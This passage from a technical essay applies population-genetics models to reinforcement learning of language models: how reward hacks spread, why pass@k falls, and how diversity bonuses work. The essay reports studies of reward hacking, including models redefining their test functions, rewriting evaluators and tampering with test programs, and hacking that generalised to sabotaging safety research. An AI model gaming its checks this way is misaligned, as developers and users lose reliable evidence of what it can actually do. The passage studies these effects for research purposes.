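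Here the wrong programs competed with correct ones that earned the same reward. Each was also an ordinary mistake on a particular task, so learning it helped little on other tasks. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs in the task with the most false positives, and all of them were different, which rules out fixation on a single program. In 12 to 14 percent of groups with any passing program, all the passing programs were wrong, so some selection for wrong programs was possible. On the leakiest tasks, however, wrong programs already made up about 95 percent of the passing ones, so their share had little room to grow. The result fits the idea that a hack must work across problems to spread, but it comes from small models and fairly short runs.

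### Starting frequency and speed

The two laws differ most in their predictions about how a hack's initial frequency affects the speed at which it spreads. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word, using a different word in each run. The table compares the two laws' predictions with the number of steps it took for half the stories to contain the word. Both predictions assume a constant advantage and take their time scale from the run with "midnight".

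| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to 50% | Replicator law | Logit-gradient law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 | 165 |

Neither law fits all the runs. The replicator law fits "forgotten" well, but the three rarest words took longer than it predicts. As far as the runs show, they also took less time than the logit-gradient law predicts. A mixture of the two laws is plausible, because the shared parameters and optimiser of a real model can weaken the penalty for being rare without removing it.

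The frequencies of the rare words are very uncertain. All five percentages in the table look like multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared just once in 640 stories, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance is compatible with a true frequency between about 0.004 and 0.9 percent. "Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because it suits the task less well, not only because it was rare. Rewarding it changed the frequencies of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, apparently because the model had to tell a different kind of story, while rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else.

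The shape of the curves is less informative, because both laws predict an S-shape. In a related experiment, the frequency of the word "silver" stayed near zero, rose to about half within roughly 20 steps, and then levelled off near 100 percent. Prime Intellect also found that the variance of the hidden reward peaked when the word appeared in about half the responses. This is true of any yes-or-no reward, since its variance is x(1−x), where x is the share of responses that earn it, so the peak doesn't help to explain what starts the rise.

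### Difficulty of the honest task

The "silver" experiment also varied how hard it was to earn the visible reward, which depended on following instructions such as avoiding commas. The word "silver" reached half of the responses after 38 steps when the instructions were practically impossible to follow, and after 58 or 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at following them. This agrees with the prediction that hacks spread fastest when honest success is rare.

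However, the hack also spread quickly on very easy tasks, after 47 and 51 steps, even though the model had a perfect visible score from the start. In the hack-against-honest model, a hack has almost no advantage when honest work nearly always passes. It spread here because Prime Intellect added the hidden reward to the visible one, so the word earned extra points even in a perfect response. If all responses in a group have the same visible score, only the word makes their rewards differ. A trainer that divides by the standard deviation then gives the word an advantage of √((1−x)/x), however small the hidden reward is.

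### Hack rates across training runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded hack rates at every step of 325 GRPO runs on programming problems. In most runs, the model could define its own version of the function that tested its program. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks.

In these experiments, the initial hack rate did not determine when hacking took over, and some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach that point. This does not contradict the results for rewarded words, because Prime Intellect varied the word while keeping the model and task fixed. Deng and colleagues also varied the model size, learning rate, number of rollouts and order of the problems.

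Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four promising orders for the training problems. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later with these than with four ordinary orders of the same problems. Hacking began early when training started with the easiest problems. They suggest that the hard problems then came together later in training, when few correct programs were available to compete with the hack, which is the effect of a low h.

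More rollouts per problem could also make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a greater chance of discovering a rare hack. Larger groups may also reinforce a rare hack more strongly once it is found. In the group calculation, for a problem with a 5 percent honest success rate, the hack's average advantage rises from 3.1 in groups of 16 to 4.1 in groups of 64, because a success can be more standard deviations above the mean in a larger group.

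The simulator gives some evidence that hacks spread between problems. It tracks one score for hacking and another for correct answers on each problem, and the outcome on one problem can change the scores on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Deng and colleagues predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model to within 11.3 percent on average. The simulator learns its interactions from data and is flexible enough to reproduce either law of selection, so its accuracy is not evidence for one over the other.

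Their results also show how much onset can vary between repeated runs. For each of eight training set-ups, they compared the median onset of five runs with that of five others that differed only in the random seed. The two medians differed by 24 percent on average and by up to 45 percent. One set-up, with a low learning rate, showed no difference, probably because hacking never reached half the rollouts before training ended. Excluding that set-up, the average difference is 27 percent.

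Chance should make the onset of a hack vary between runs when the hack is rare at first. These runs typically used 256 rollouts per step, so a hack found in 0.1 percent of rollouts would appear about once every four steps. A few early or late appearances could shift its onset considerably. A hack found in 5 percent would appear about 13 times per step, so its onset should vary much less. Comparing the spread of onset times for rare and common hacks would test this explanation.

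### When hacks fail to take over

Reward hacks sometimes take over in only some runs of an experiment. *Checking the Checkers* used a language model as a yes-or-no verifier, and five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the verifier accepted. Chance may decide whether a hack takes over, or the other five runs might also have collapsed with more training. Under the logit-gradient law, a small difference in a rare hack's early growth can delay its takeover past the end of a run.

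Differences between models are at least as large. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved number puzzles in an environment where they could tamper with the test program. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Where hacking spread, it peaked at 80 to 90 percent of rollouts. On programming problems from outside the training environment, *Countdown-Code* found that Qwen3-8B's hack rate rose from 3 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. It says reinforcement learning triggered the hacking, but at 3 percent, hacking was already common enough for selection to amplify.

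EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was harder than expected to produce with reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking between problems. Yet Deng and colleagues saw hacking take over in Qwen 3 models when every problem had the same loophole. If the exploits differ between problems, each one gets less reinforcement and has less chance to spread, which could explain the contrast, as could differences in the training set-up.

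Hacking can also become rarer before it takes over. *Checking the Checkers* describes runs in which a model's first attempts to rewrite its evaluator failed and became less frequent, and a later form of the hack succeeded. In one model, the hack rate eventually reached 99.9 percent. This pattern makes sense if a clumsy hack scores below average and a better version, once the model produces it, scores above average. A hack that always passes could not produce it. Researchers who group both versions into one variant would see its fitness change from negative to positive.

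Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) is probably the best-known study of hacking learned in realistic coding environments, but its design is poorly suited to testing the effect of a hack's starting frequency. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) followed that design in 500-step GRPO runs with four open models. The models learned about the test environment beforehand, either from the system prompt or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. This can make the hack more common at the start and may also make the model better at carrying it out.

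To distinguish the laws, researchers need to measure how often a model hacks and how often it succeeds honestly on each problem before training, then track training runs with many random seeds. Deng and colleagues have collected such data and plan to release them. For the test-replacement loophole, they sampled 1,024 answers per problem before training, so a hack with a share of 0.1 percent would appear only about once per problem. Pooling samples across problems would give a much better estimate of the overall rate, but measuring rare hacks on individual problems would require more samples.

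## Why pass@k can fall: selection across problems

The models of a single problem do not explain a well-known result. A trained model usually beats its base model at the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts per problem the base model often solves more problems. Losing correct methods cannot cause this by itself, because pass@k on one problem depends only on the success rate r, not on the number of correct methods. With a perfect verifier and independent scores, an update on a problem also never lowers r for that problem, to first order.

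Pass@k on a benchmark can therefore fall only if r falls on some of its problems. Benchmarks usually consist of problems the model did not train on, so any change in r on them comes from updates for other problems, which alter the same parameters.

Suppose training makes a model more confident on every problem, with the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. On problem A, the right answer starts with a probability of 60 percent and a single wrong answer has the other 40 percent. On problem B, the right answer starts at 5 percent and two wrong answers have 55 and 40 percent. Halving the temperature raises the chance of a right answer on A to 69 percent and lowers it on B to 0.5 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 32.5 to 34.9 percent, while average pass@64 falls from 98 to 65 percent.

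The two averages can move in opposite directions because a large k gives hard problems more weight. A small change in a problem's success rate r changes its pass@k by k(1−r)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 64, this factor is about 47 at a success rate of 0.5 percent, 2.5 at 5 percent and practically zero at 60 percent. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same expression to study conflicts between pass@1 and pass@k.

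### How an update for one problem affects another

Suppose the trainer updates the model on rollout y to problem x, with advantage A. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give the effect on an answer y′ to another problem x′:

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηAK, where K = ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)

K measures how much the two answers overlap in their use of the parameters. Nguyen and colleagues speak of negative interference when learning to solve some problems makes correct answers to others less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers to x′ add up to 1, its success rate r′ changes by

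Δr′ ≈ ηA r′(1−r′)(K₊ − K₋)

Here K₊ is the average overlap of y with the right answers to x′, and K₋ is its average overlap with the wrong ones. Rewarding y therefore harms performance on x′ if y overlaps more, on average, with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

A partial parallel in genetics is hitchhiking, in which an allele with no benefit of its own can spread because it lies close to a beneficial one on the same chromosome. Genes that are close together tend to be inherited together, which biologists call linkage. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh analysed hitchhiking in 1974.

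The comparison with hitchhiking is only suggestive. Recombination, the exchange of segments between chromosomes, gradually separates linked genes, and a language model has no such process. A parameter that affects many behaviours is closer to a single gene that influences several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. Hitchhiking also describes alleles within one population, whereas the shares for each prompt add up to 1 separately, so success on one problem does not have to come at the expense of another. Often the same update helps both.

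### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning tasks before and after training. Their main mathematics comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

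A separate experiment tracked Qwen2.5-7B through 450 steps of GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. It tested the model on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
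| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall on the training problems conflicts most clearly with the one-problem models, because the trainer was directly rewarding correct answers there. The net loss was 58 solved problems. The larger fall on held-out problems came mostly late in training, when the model was mainly specialising in its training set. Between steps 300 and 450, pass@1 rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but by only 1.2 on the held-out problems, where pass@256 fell by 2.7.

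Early losses in pass@k were small, and some algorithms showed none. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 percent. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored slightly above the base model.

The losses also appear in lists of individual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model no longer solved four that its base model had solved, and solved one that its base model had not. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100 percent and the number that the model never solved.

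Lucky guesses make pass@k at large k hard to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Guessing therefore does not account for most of the base model's successes in that small sample.

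Lucky guesses may matter more for weaker models. Nguyen and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 48.2 percent of AIME 2025 problems within about a thousand attempts before GRPO and 25.3 percent after it, while its single-attempt accuracy was below 0.4 percent both times. A model that guesses many different numbers will sometimes hit the right one, so guessing fewer numbers would lower pass@k even if the model had lost no ability to reason. Pass@k also fell for other models. Across three models and four benchmarks, pass@k at large k fell in 10 of 12 comparisons and rose in two.

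A general gain in confidence, as in the example of problems A and B, explains only part of the fall. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Temperature acts on every token alike, so raising it cannot exactly undo the effect of training, but the result suggests that training had also changed which answers the model was most likely to give.

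### From solved problems to unsolved ones

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) describes a direct test for effects between problems. A problem that the model has never solved produces only silent groups, and so no reward-driven updates of its own. If problems were independent, the model would keep sampling from its original distribution on that problem until its first success. Training should then find at least as many solutions as drawing the same number of samples from the unchanged base model, apart from chance.

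Song and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, counting every problem solved at least once during training. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually fell behind the base models. They also produced fewer distinct final answers on the problems they had yet to solve. Song and colleagues call this spread of narrowing from solved to unsolved problems a transfer of diversity degradation.

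A modest transfer from other problems can lower pass@k substantially. A right answer with a share of 0.1 percent has an 80 percent chance of appearing in 1,600 samples. If updates for other problems halve its share before it first appears, the chance falls to 55 percent. Narrowing among wrong answers can also lower this chance, since the right answer may be among those the model stops producing.

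Plyusov and colleagues trained a small transformer with about three million parameters on a million mazes and tested it on 256 others. The early dip in pass@k shows the same effect without competition between correct methods, because each maze had only one accepted path. However, such competition could not have lowered pass@k even if each maze had many accepted paths, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

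In the final maze results, the model trained with groups of eight solved 72.2 percent of mazes at the first attempt and 73.4 percent within 256 attempts. Almost every maze therefore had a success rate close to either 100 percent or zero.

A theorem prover has shown a similar plateau. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a 7B model that writes proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. It proved 38 of 244 theorems within 16 attempts, 42 within 32, and still 42 within 64. On nearly half the theorems, all its recorded attempts began with the same proof command. When Burton supplied a range of openings and hints, the model proved 60 theorems within 64 attempts. Most of the extra theorems it proved within 16 attempts were ones that other provers solved routinely.

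This is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused a loss. Burton compared 32 and 64 samples only once, and a prover without reinforcement learning also solved no more theorems with 32 samples than with 16. The base model proved no theorems, mostly leaving a placeholder or repeating the statement, so the trained model's pass@k could not have been lower than the base model's. The test conditions may also have lowered the trained model's score, since *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reports that the model proved 60.2 percent of the same benchmark by writing whole proofs.

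### Does interference cause the fall?

Song's comparison shows that updates for some problems affect others, but not which updates are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure these effects in two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They sampled answers from the base model and tracked how updates for other problems changed the probability of the correct answers. These changes became increasingly negative and, between pairs of checkpoints, correlated strongly with the change in pass@128.

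The correlation fits the interference explanation but does not establish it. Both quantities tend to fall during training, so checkpoints far apart would show large falls in both even if neither caused the other. The measure also tracks the likelihood of correct answers that the base model wrote. These answers can become less likely because the model has moved to another correct method, in which case r need not fall.

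Direct comparisons of gradients have had mixed results. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little conflict between the gradients of right and wrong rollouts, and no clear difference between hard problems the model learned and those it did not. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found almost no overlap between the average gradients for mathematics and question answering, yet accuracy in mathematics later fell. Averages over the whole network can hide conflicts in particular parts of it.

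The side effects of training are easier to see on tasks that differ more from the training task. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with groups of eight. The model's average pass@1 on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions rose from 9.3 to 17.1 percent, but its average pass@256 fell from 70.7 to 55.9 percent. The science questions are multiple choice, so varied guessing helped the base model on them.

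The order of training can matter too. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model trained on mathematics and then on chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone. A model trained in the reverse order scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone.

### Habits that spread beyond the problems that reward them

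The closest case to hitchhiking in the pass@k literature involves a whole style of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary language was initially more accurate on their training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. Training on their problems made the model use ordinary language on Minerva too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8 to 24.0 percent, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7 to 65.1 percent.

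Losing methods can therefore lower pass@k when the model's preference for the surviving method carries over to a problem that needed the abandoned one. It does not lower pass@k on a problem where the surviving method works equally well. This resembles biological migration between habitats more than genetic linkage. So much pollen from plants adapted to one soil can reach a neighbouring field that alleles suited to the first soil become common there and do harm.

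Behaviour learned alongside reward hacks may be another case. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in realistic coding environments, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. This is closer to classic hitchhiking, since selection for one behaviour also made unrewarded behaviours more common.

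The connection depended on how the model interpreted the hack. When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misconduct became much rarer. Genetic linkage does not depend on interpretation in this way, so a better explanation may be that the model had learned a broad disposition, such as ignoring what its users want, that affected several behaviours.

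### Can training add what the base model almost never does?

If training mainly changes the frequencies of existing answers, the base model might limit what a trained model can do. Neither law of selection can raise a variant's probability from zero, so training could make a correct solution common only if it was already in the base model's support, which is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero.

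The weak premise is that some solutions lie outside this support, because a softmax never produces an exact zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *The Invisible Leash?* and replace zero with a small threshold, below which an answer is unlikely to appear in a realistic number of samples. With 8,192 samples, an answer needs a probability of about 0.04 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing. Raising an answer's probability above the threshold is difficult in practice, but it has not been proven impossible.

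The argument is also weaker for solutions made of several steps. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 percent. The whole proof has a probability of one in a million and would probably not appear in 8,192 samples. But each step would appear in about 8 percent of groups of eight, and other training problems might reward it separately. If training on those problems raised the probability of each step to 50 percent, the full proof would appear in 12.5 percent of attempts. Recombination in biology similarly brings together beneficial alleles that arose in different individuals.

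Wu, Xuan and colleagues looked for such gains by sampling base and trained models up to 16,384 times per problem. Their tests covered mathematics, science, factual questions, code and puzzles.

| Trained model | Both solved | Only the base model solved | Only the trained model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
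| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

The paper calls these cases "completions", but the 1,547 in mathematics match the number of problems in the six benchmarks, so the table seems to count solved problems. It would not show that a model had lost some of its methods on a problem that both versions solved. Even if the same model were sampled twice, it would solve a few problems in each round that it missed in the other, so the difference between 23 and 16 means little. But chance cannot plausibly explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

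Losses usually outnumber gains in these results, but gains do occur. The base model probably had a very low success rate on the 48 problems that only the trained ProRL model solved. Performance on some tasks, including a graph-colouring puzzle, clearly improved even at large k.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths all exist in the base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers to two AIME problems. Two problems are far too few to support such a general claim, and the trained models in their study were trained mostly on tasks that the base models could already do. They also found that a 7B model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model. In biological terms, imitation brings in variants from outside by migration, so selection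 does not have to start from the model's own rare answers.

### Longer training and new combinations

ProRL is the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model solves. It trained a 1.5B reasoning model for much longer than usual on varied tasks, using a KL penalty and periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the trained model. ProRL attributes earlier failures to short training and to testing in fields such as mathematics, where the base models had already been trained extensively.

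The figures of Wu, Xuan and colleagues support part of this account. Of ProRL's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, but so were 113 of its 175 losses. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3 percent of the problems with 8,192 attempts per problem, while ProRL solved 83.3 percent. The two groups studied closely related models and reached different conclusions largely because ProRL's developers emphasised the tasks with gains, while Wu, Xuan and colleagues counted gains and losses together.

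Experiments on combining skills test the recombination argument more directly, and they show that practising the skills separately is often not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69 percent accuracy on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on individual skills helped less with combined tasks than training on combined tasks helped with the individual skills.

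Models do better when the training problems already require some combination. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4B model averaged 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 40.3 percent under ordinary training, and a 30B model averaged 78.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that in the Countdown number game, models learned to solve larger problems and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. Models can therefore form new routes on the same task where other models lost known ones.

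Researchers disagree about how much a model must already combine skills before reinforcement learning can help. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning substantially improved models that had first seen two-part worked examples, but did not improve at all those that had learned only the individual calculations. The paper notes a tension with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adapted Yuan's string-transformation tasks and also found that reinforcement learning improved generalisation to chains of different lengths.

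The different results may depend on whether the model ever succeeds by chance. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string transformations. Direct reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3 percent. Supervised training on combined examples raised it to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent with half the total token budget of the direct run. Selection can strengthen a rare combination, but not if all the samples in each group receive the same reward.

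Tool use may make useful combinations easier to reach. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of Yue's result. Training mostly reweighted strategies that the base model already used and improved how the agent integrated retrieved information. This supports the recombination argument, because improving several familiar steps can make common a sequence that was once very unlikely.

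Scale may also change the pattern. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with one trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as Yue's largest. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening. Some of the early rise could reflect the model learning to write out its reasoning and finish in the required format, which is why coverage first rose in the Countdown experiments. Tang and colleagues also believe that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining, but their experiment did not test this.

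Most of the 2025 evidence for a limit comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and reasoning systems have since gone well beyond those models' results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. It is unclear how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning, since larger pretrained models and longer searches probably contributed too. But the proof means that the pass@k losses measured in 2025 are not a general limit on what trained systems can discover.

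## Ways to keep variation, and what they reveal

Chance, selection for common methods, and side effects of training on one problem on the model's answers to others could all narrow its behaviour in the same training run. Each remedy adds a known force, so its result can help tell these causes apart, provided they would produce different results.

### The KL penalty as migration

The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its reference model, much as steady migration from a mainland keeps an island's population close to the mainland's. Let π_ref be the reference model's probabilities and β the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then

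π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

Two correct answers earn the same reward, so the exponential factor cancels from their ratio. If three methods start with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the correct answers, they should end with the same split. Dang and colleagues reached this conclusion for their model with several good arms. The penalty restores the initial ratios among correct answers but does not make their shares equal.

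The penalty also preserves some wrong answers, and this is the interior equilibrium described in *Rate or Fate?*. In the single-score model, with groups of eight, β = 1 and a reference success rate of 50 percent, reward and penalty balance at a success rate of about 91 percent. With β = 0.1, they balance where fewer than one answer in a billion is wrong.

The comparison with migration fails for methods that have already become rare. Migrants arrive at the same rate even after an island has lost an allele, but the KL penalty's effect depends on the model's own probabilities. With plain gradient steps, its pull on a method's score is roughly proportional to p log(p_ref/p), where p is the method's current share and p_ref its share in the reference model. If a method has fallen from 2 to 0.2 percent, falling further to 0.02 percent cuts the pull to about a fifth. The penalty should therefore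 prevent depletion better than it reverses it. Replacing the reference model during training, as ProRL does, weakens the protection further, because the penalty then pulls methods toward their shares at the time of replacement instead of their original shares.

Much of the evidence for collapse comes from runs without a KL penalty. Rad, Lochab, Plyusov and their colleagues all switched it off in their main experiments. These runs show what reward-driven updates can do, but not how much variety a well-chosen penalty would have preserved.

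### When the best solution is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the distribution that maximises the regularised objective can itself be narrow. In that case, better optimisation would not help, because it would bring the model closer to that narrow distribution.

The formula for π* allows this in two ways. First, if the reference model uses one method for 99 percent of its correct answers, so does the optimum. Second, small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely at the start, but a formatting bonus makes their rewards 1.00 and 0.95. At the optimum, the first is 1.6 times as likely as the second when β is 0.1, and 148 times as likely when β is 0.01.

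*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be very small. If an answer is 148 times less likely than its rival, a user who draws ten samples will probably never see it.

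*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to maximising the average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The sampling probability then cancels, and the average update becomes Σ reward(y) ∇ log π(y). This pushes the model towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so that equally rewarded outcomes are equally likely.

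The average reward is the same for any split among equally rewarded answers, so it cannot be the whole cause of the narrowing. To test whether plain gradient steps cause it, researchers could train one model with plain gradient steps and another with natural gradient steps on the same objective. Both models should end up narrow if the optimum is narrow, but the one trained with natural gradient steps should keep the original ratios if the plain steps are the cause.

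### A bonus that reverses the competition

G2RPO, the method that Rad and colleagues built on their equations, pays extra for rare correct methods. This is negative frequency dependence, as when predators learn to look for the most common colour of prey and overlook the rare ones. A correct answer that uses method i receives the bonus

Bᵢ = λ (1/(K yᵢ) − 1)

where K is the number of correct methods, yᵢ is the method's share of the correct answers and λ sets the strength. With four methods, one that supplies 10 percent of the correct answers earns +1.5λ, and one that supplies 70 percent earns −0.64λ.

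With plain gradient steps, a bonus changes a method's score in proportion to the method's share of all answers, which is (1−p)yᵢ when p is the share of wrong answers. The score therefore changes at the rate

η(1−p) yᵢ Bᵢ = ηλ(1−p)(1/K − yᵢ)

The 1/K term is the same for every correct method, so the softmax cancels it. The rest pushes each method down in proportion to its share, whereas the ordinary reward pushes it up in proportion to its share. Together they give

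dyᵢ/dt = [κ(p) − ηλ(1−p)] yᵢ (yᵢ − C₊)

Here κ(p) = η√(p(1−p)) and C₊ = Σ yⱼ², as before. The bracket is negative when λ exceeds √(p/(1−p)), which is 1 at 50 percent accuracy and one third at 90 percent. G2RPO's schedule sets λ to 1.5 times this threshold, which makes the bracket −0.5κ(p). The methods then move towards equal shares half as fast as GRPO would drive them apart.

Under the logit-gradient law, the bonus also slows the fall in wrong answers whenever the correct methods have unequal shares, but under the replicator law it leaves that fall unchanged, because it averages zero over the correct answers. In training, a larger λ did slow the fall. When Rad and colleagues gave wrong answers a compensating penalty derived from the logit-gradient law, the curve largely returned to that of GRPO. These results support the logit-gradient law, although the bonus could also have slowed learning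 by making the model's writing more erratic.

### New methods or new wording?

With the modified reward, G2RPO, the 14B model produced 10.25 clusters of correct answers per prompt, compared with 1.45 with GRPO. The 7B model produced 6.40 with G2RPO and 1.97 with GRPO. Accuracy on the two AIME tests was 1.4 to 7.9 points higher with G2RPO than with GRPO. The largest gain, for the 14B model on AIME 2024, is less certain because the final accuracy is 53.8 percent in the paper's table but 52.2 percent on its training curve.

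The cluster counts cannot show that the model learned new methods, because the same clustering rule determined the bonus. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, with 11 in one cluster and one in another. Before any clipping, G2RPO's basic schedule gives the single rollout a total advantage of about 4.9 and each of the other 11 about 0.18. A rollout that differs only in layout could receive the larger advantage if the embedding model placed it far enough from the rest. The trained model would then be exploiting the clustering rule, much as a reward hack exploits a faulty test.

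The entropy figures raise the same suspicion. In the 14B model, token entropy was 0.87 before training, 0.18 after GRPO and 1.90 after G2RPO. The rise to more than twice the original level mostly reflects less predictable wording, since the model's choice of solution method barely affects token entropy.

There is some evidence of real variety too. On the AIME geometry problem described earlier, Rad and colleagues sorted 32 rollouts from each version of the 7B model by method of proof:

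| Method | Before training | GRPO | G2RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, area and Pythagoras | 27 | 30 | 19 |
| Semiperimeter | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Brahmagupta's formula | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Coordinates | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Trigonometry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between GRPO and G2RPO. The problem was not in the training data, so the model had not earned bonuses on it. But the researchers chose this problem as an illustration, and the percentages printed beside the G2RPO counts match a slightly different set of counts. The bonus most likely increased the variety of both methods and wording, in unknown proportions.

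### Aiming for equal shares

Lochab and colleagues start from the distribution they want, in which every answer is correct and all correct answers are equally likely. They prove that this distribution keeps the most probability in the worst case if some correct answers later stop working. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log r − τ KL(u‖y)

where r is the success rate, u gives every correct answer the same share and y is the model's actual split. The first term is at most zero, and reaches zero only when every answer is correct. The second is also at most zero, and reaches zero only when the shares are equal. The desired distribution is therefore the unique optimum for any positive τ.

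The training algorithm is weaker than this theorem suggests. It keeps the total advantage of the correct rollouts the same as in GRPO and gives more of it to the rarer ones. In the model with independent scores, the score of correct variant i then rises in proportion to

(1−τ) yᵢ + τ/K

The second term is equal for all correct variants and cancels, so the competition continues at 1−τ times its original speed, or 80 percent with the τ of 0.2 that Lochab and colleagues used. In the earlier worked example, the final split would be about 91/6/3 instead of 94/4/2. Once the success rate exceeded 1−τ, the exact gradient of their objective would push the shares together, even in groups where every answer is correct. Their algorithm does nothing in those groups because there is no advantage to redistribute.

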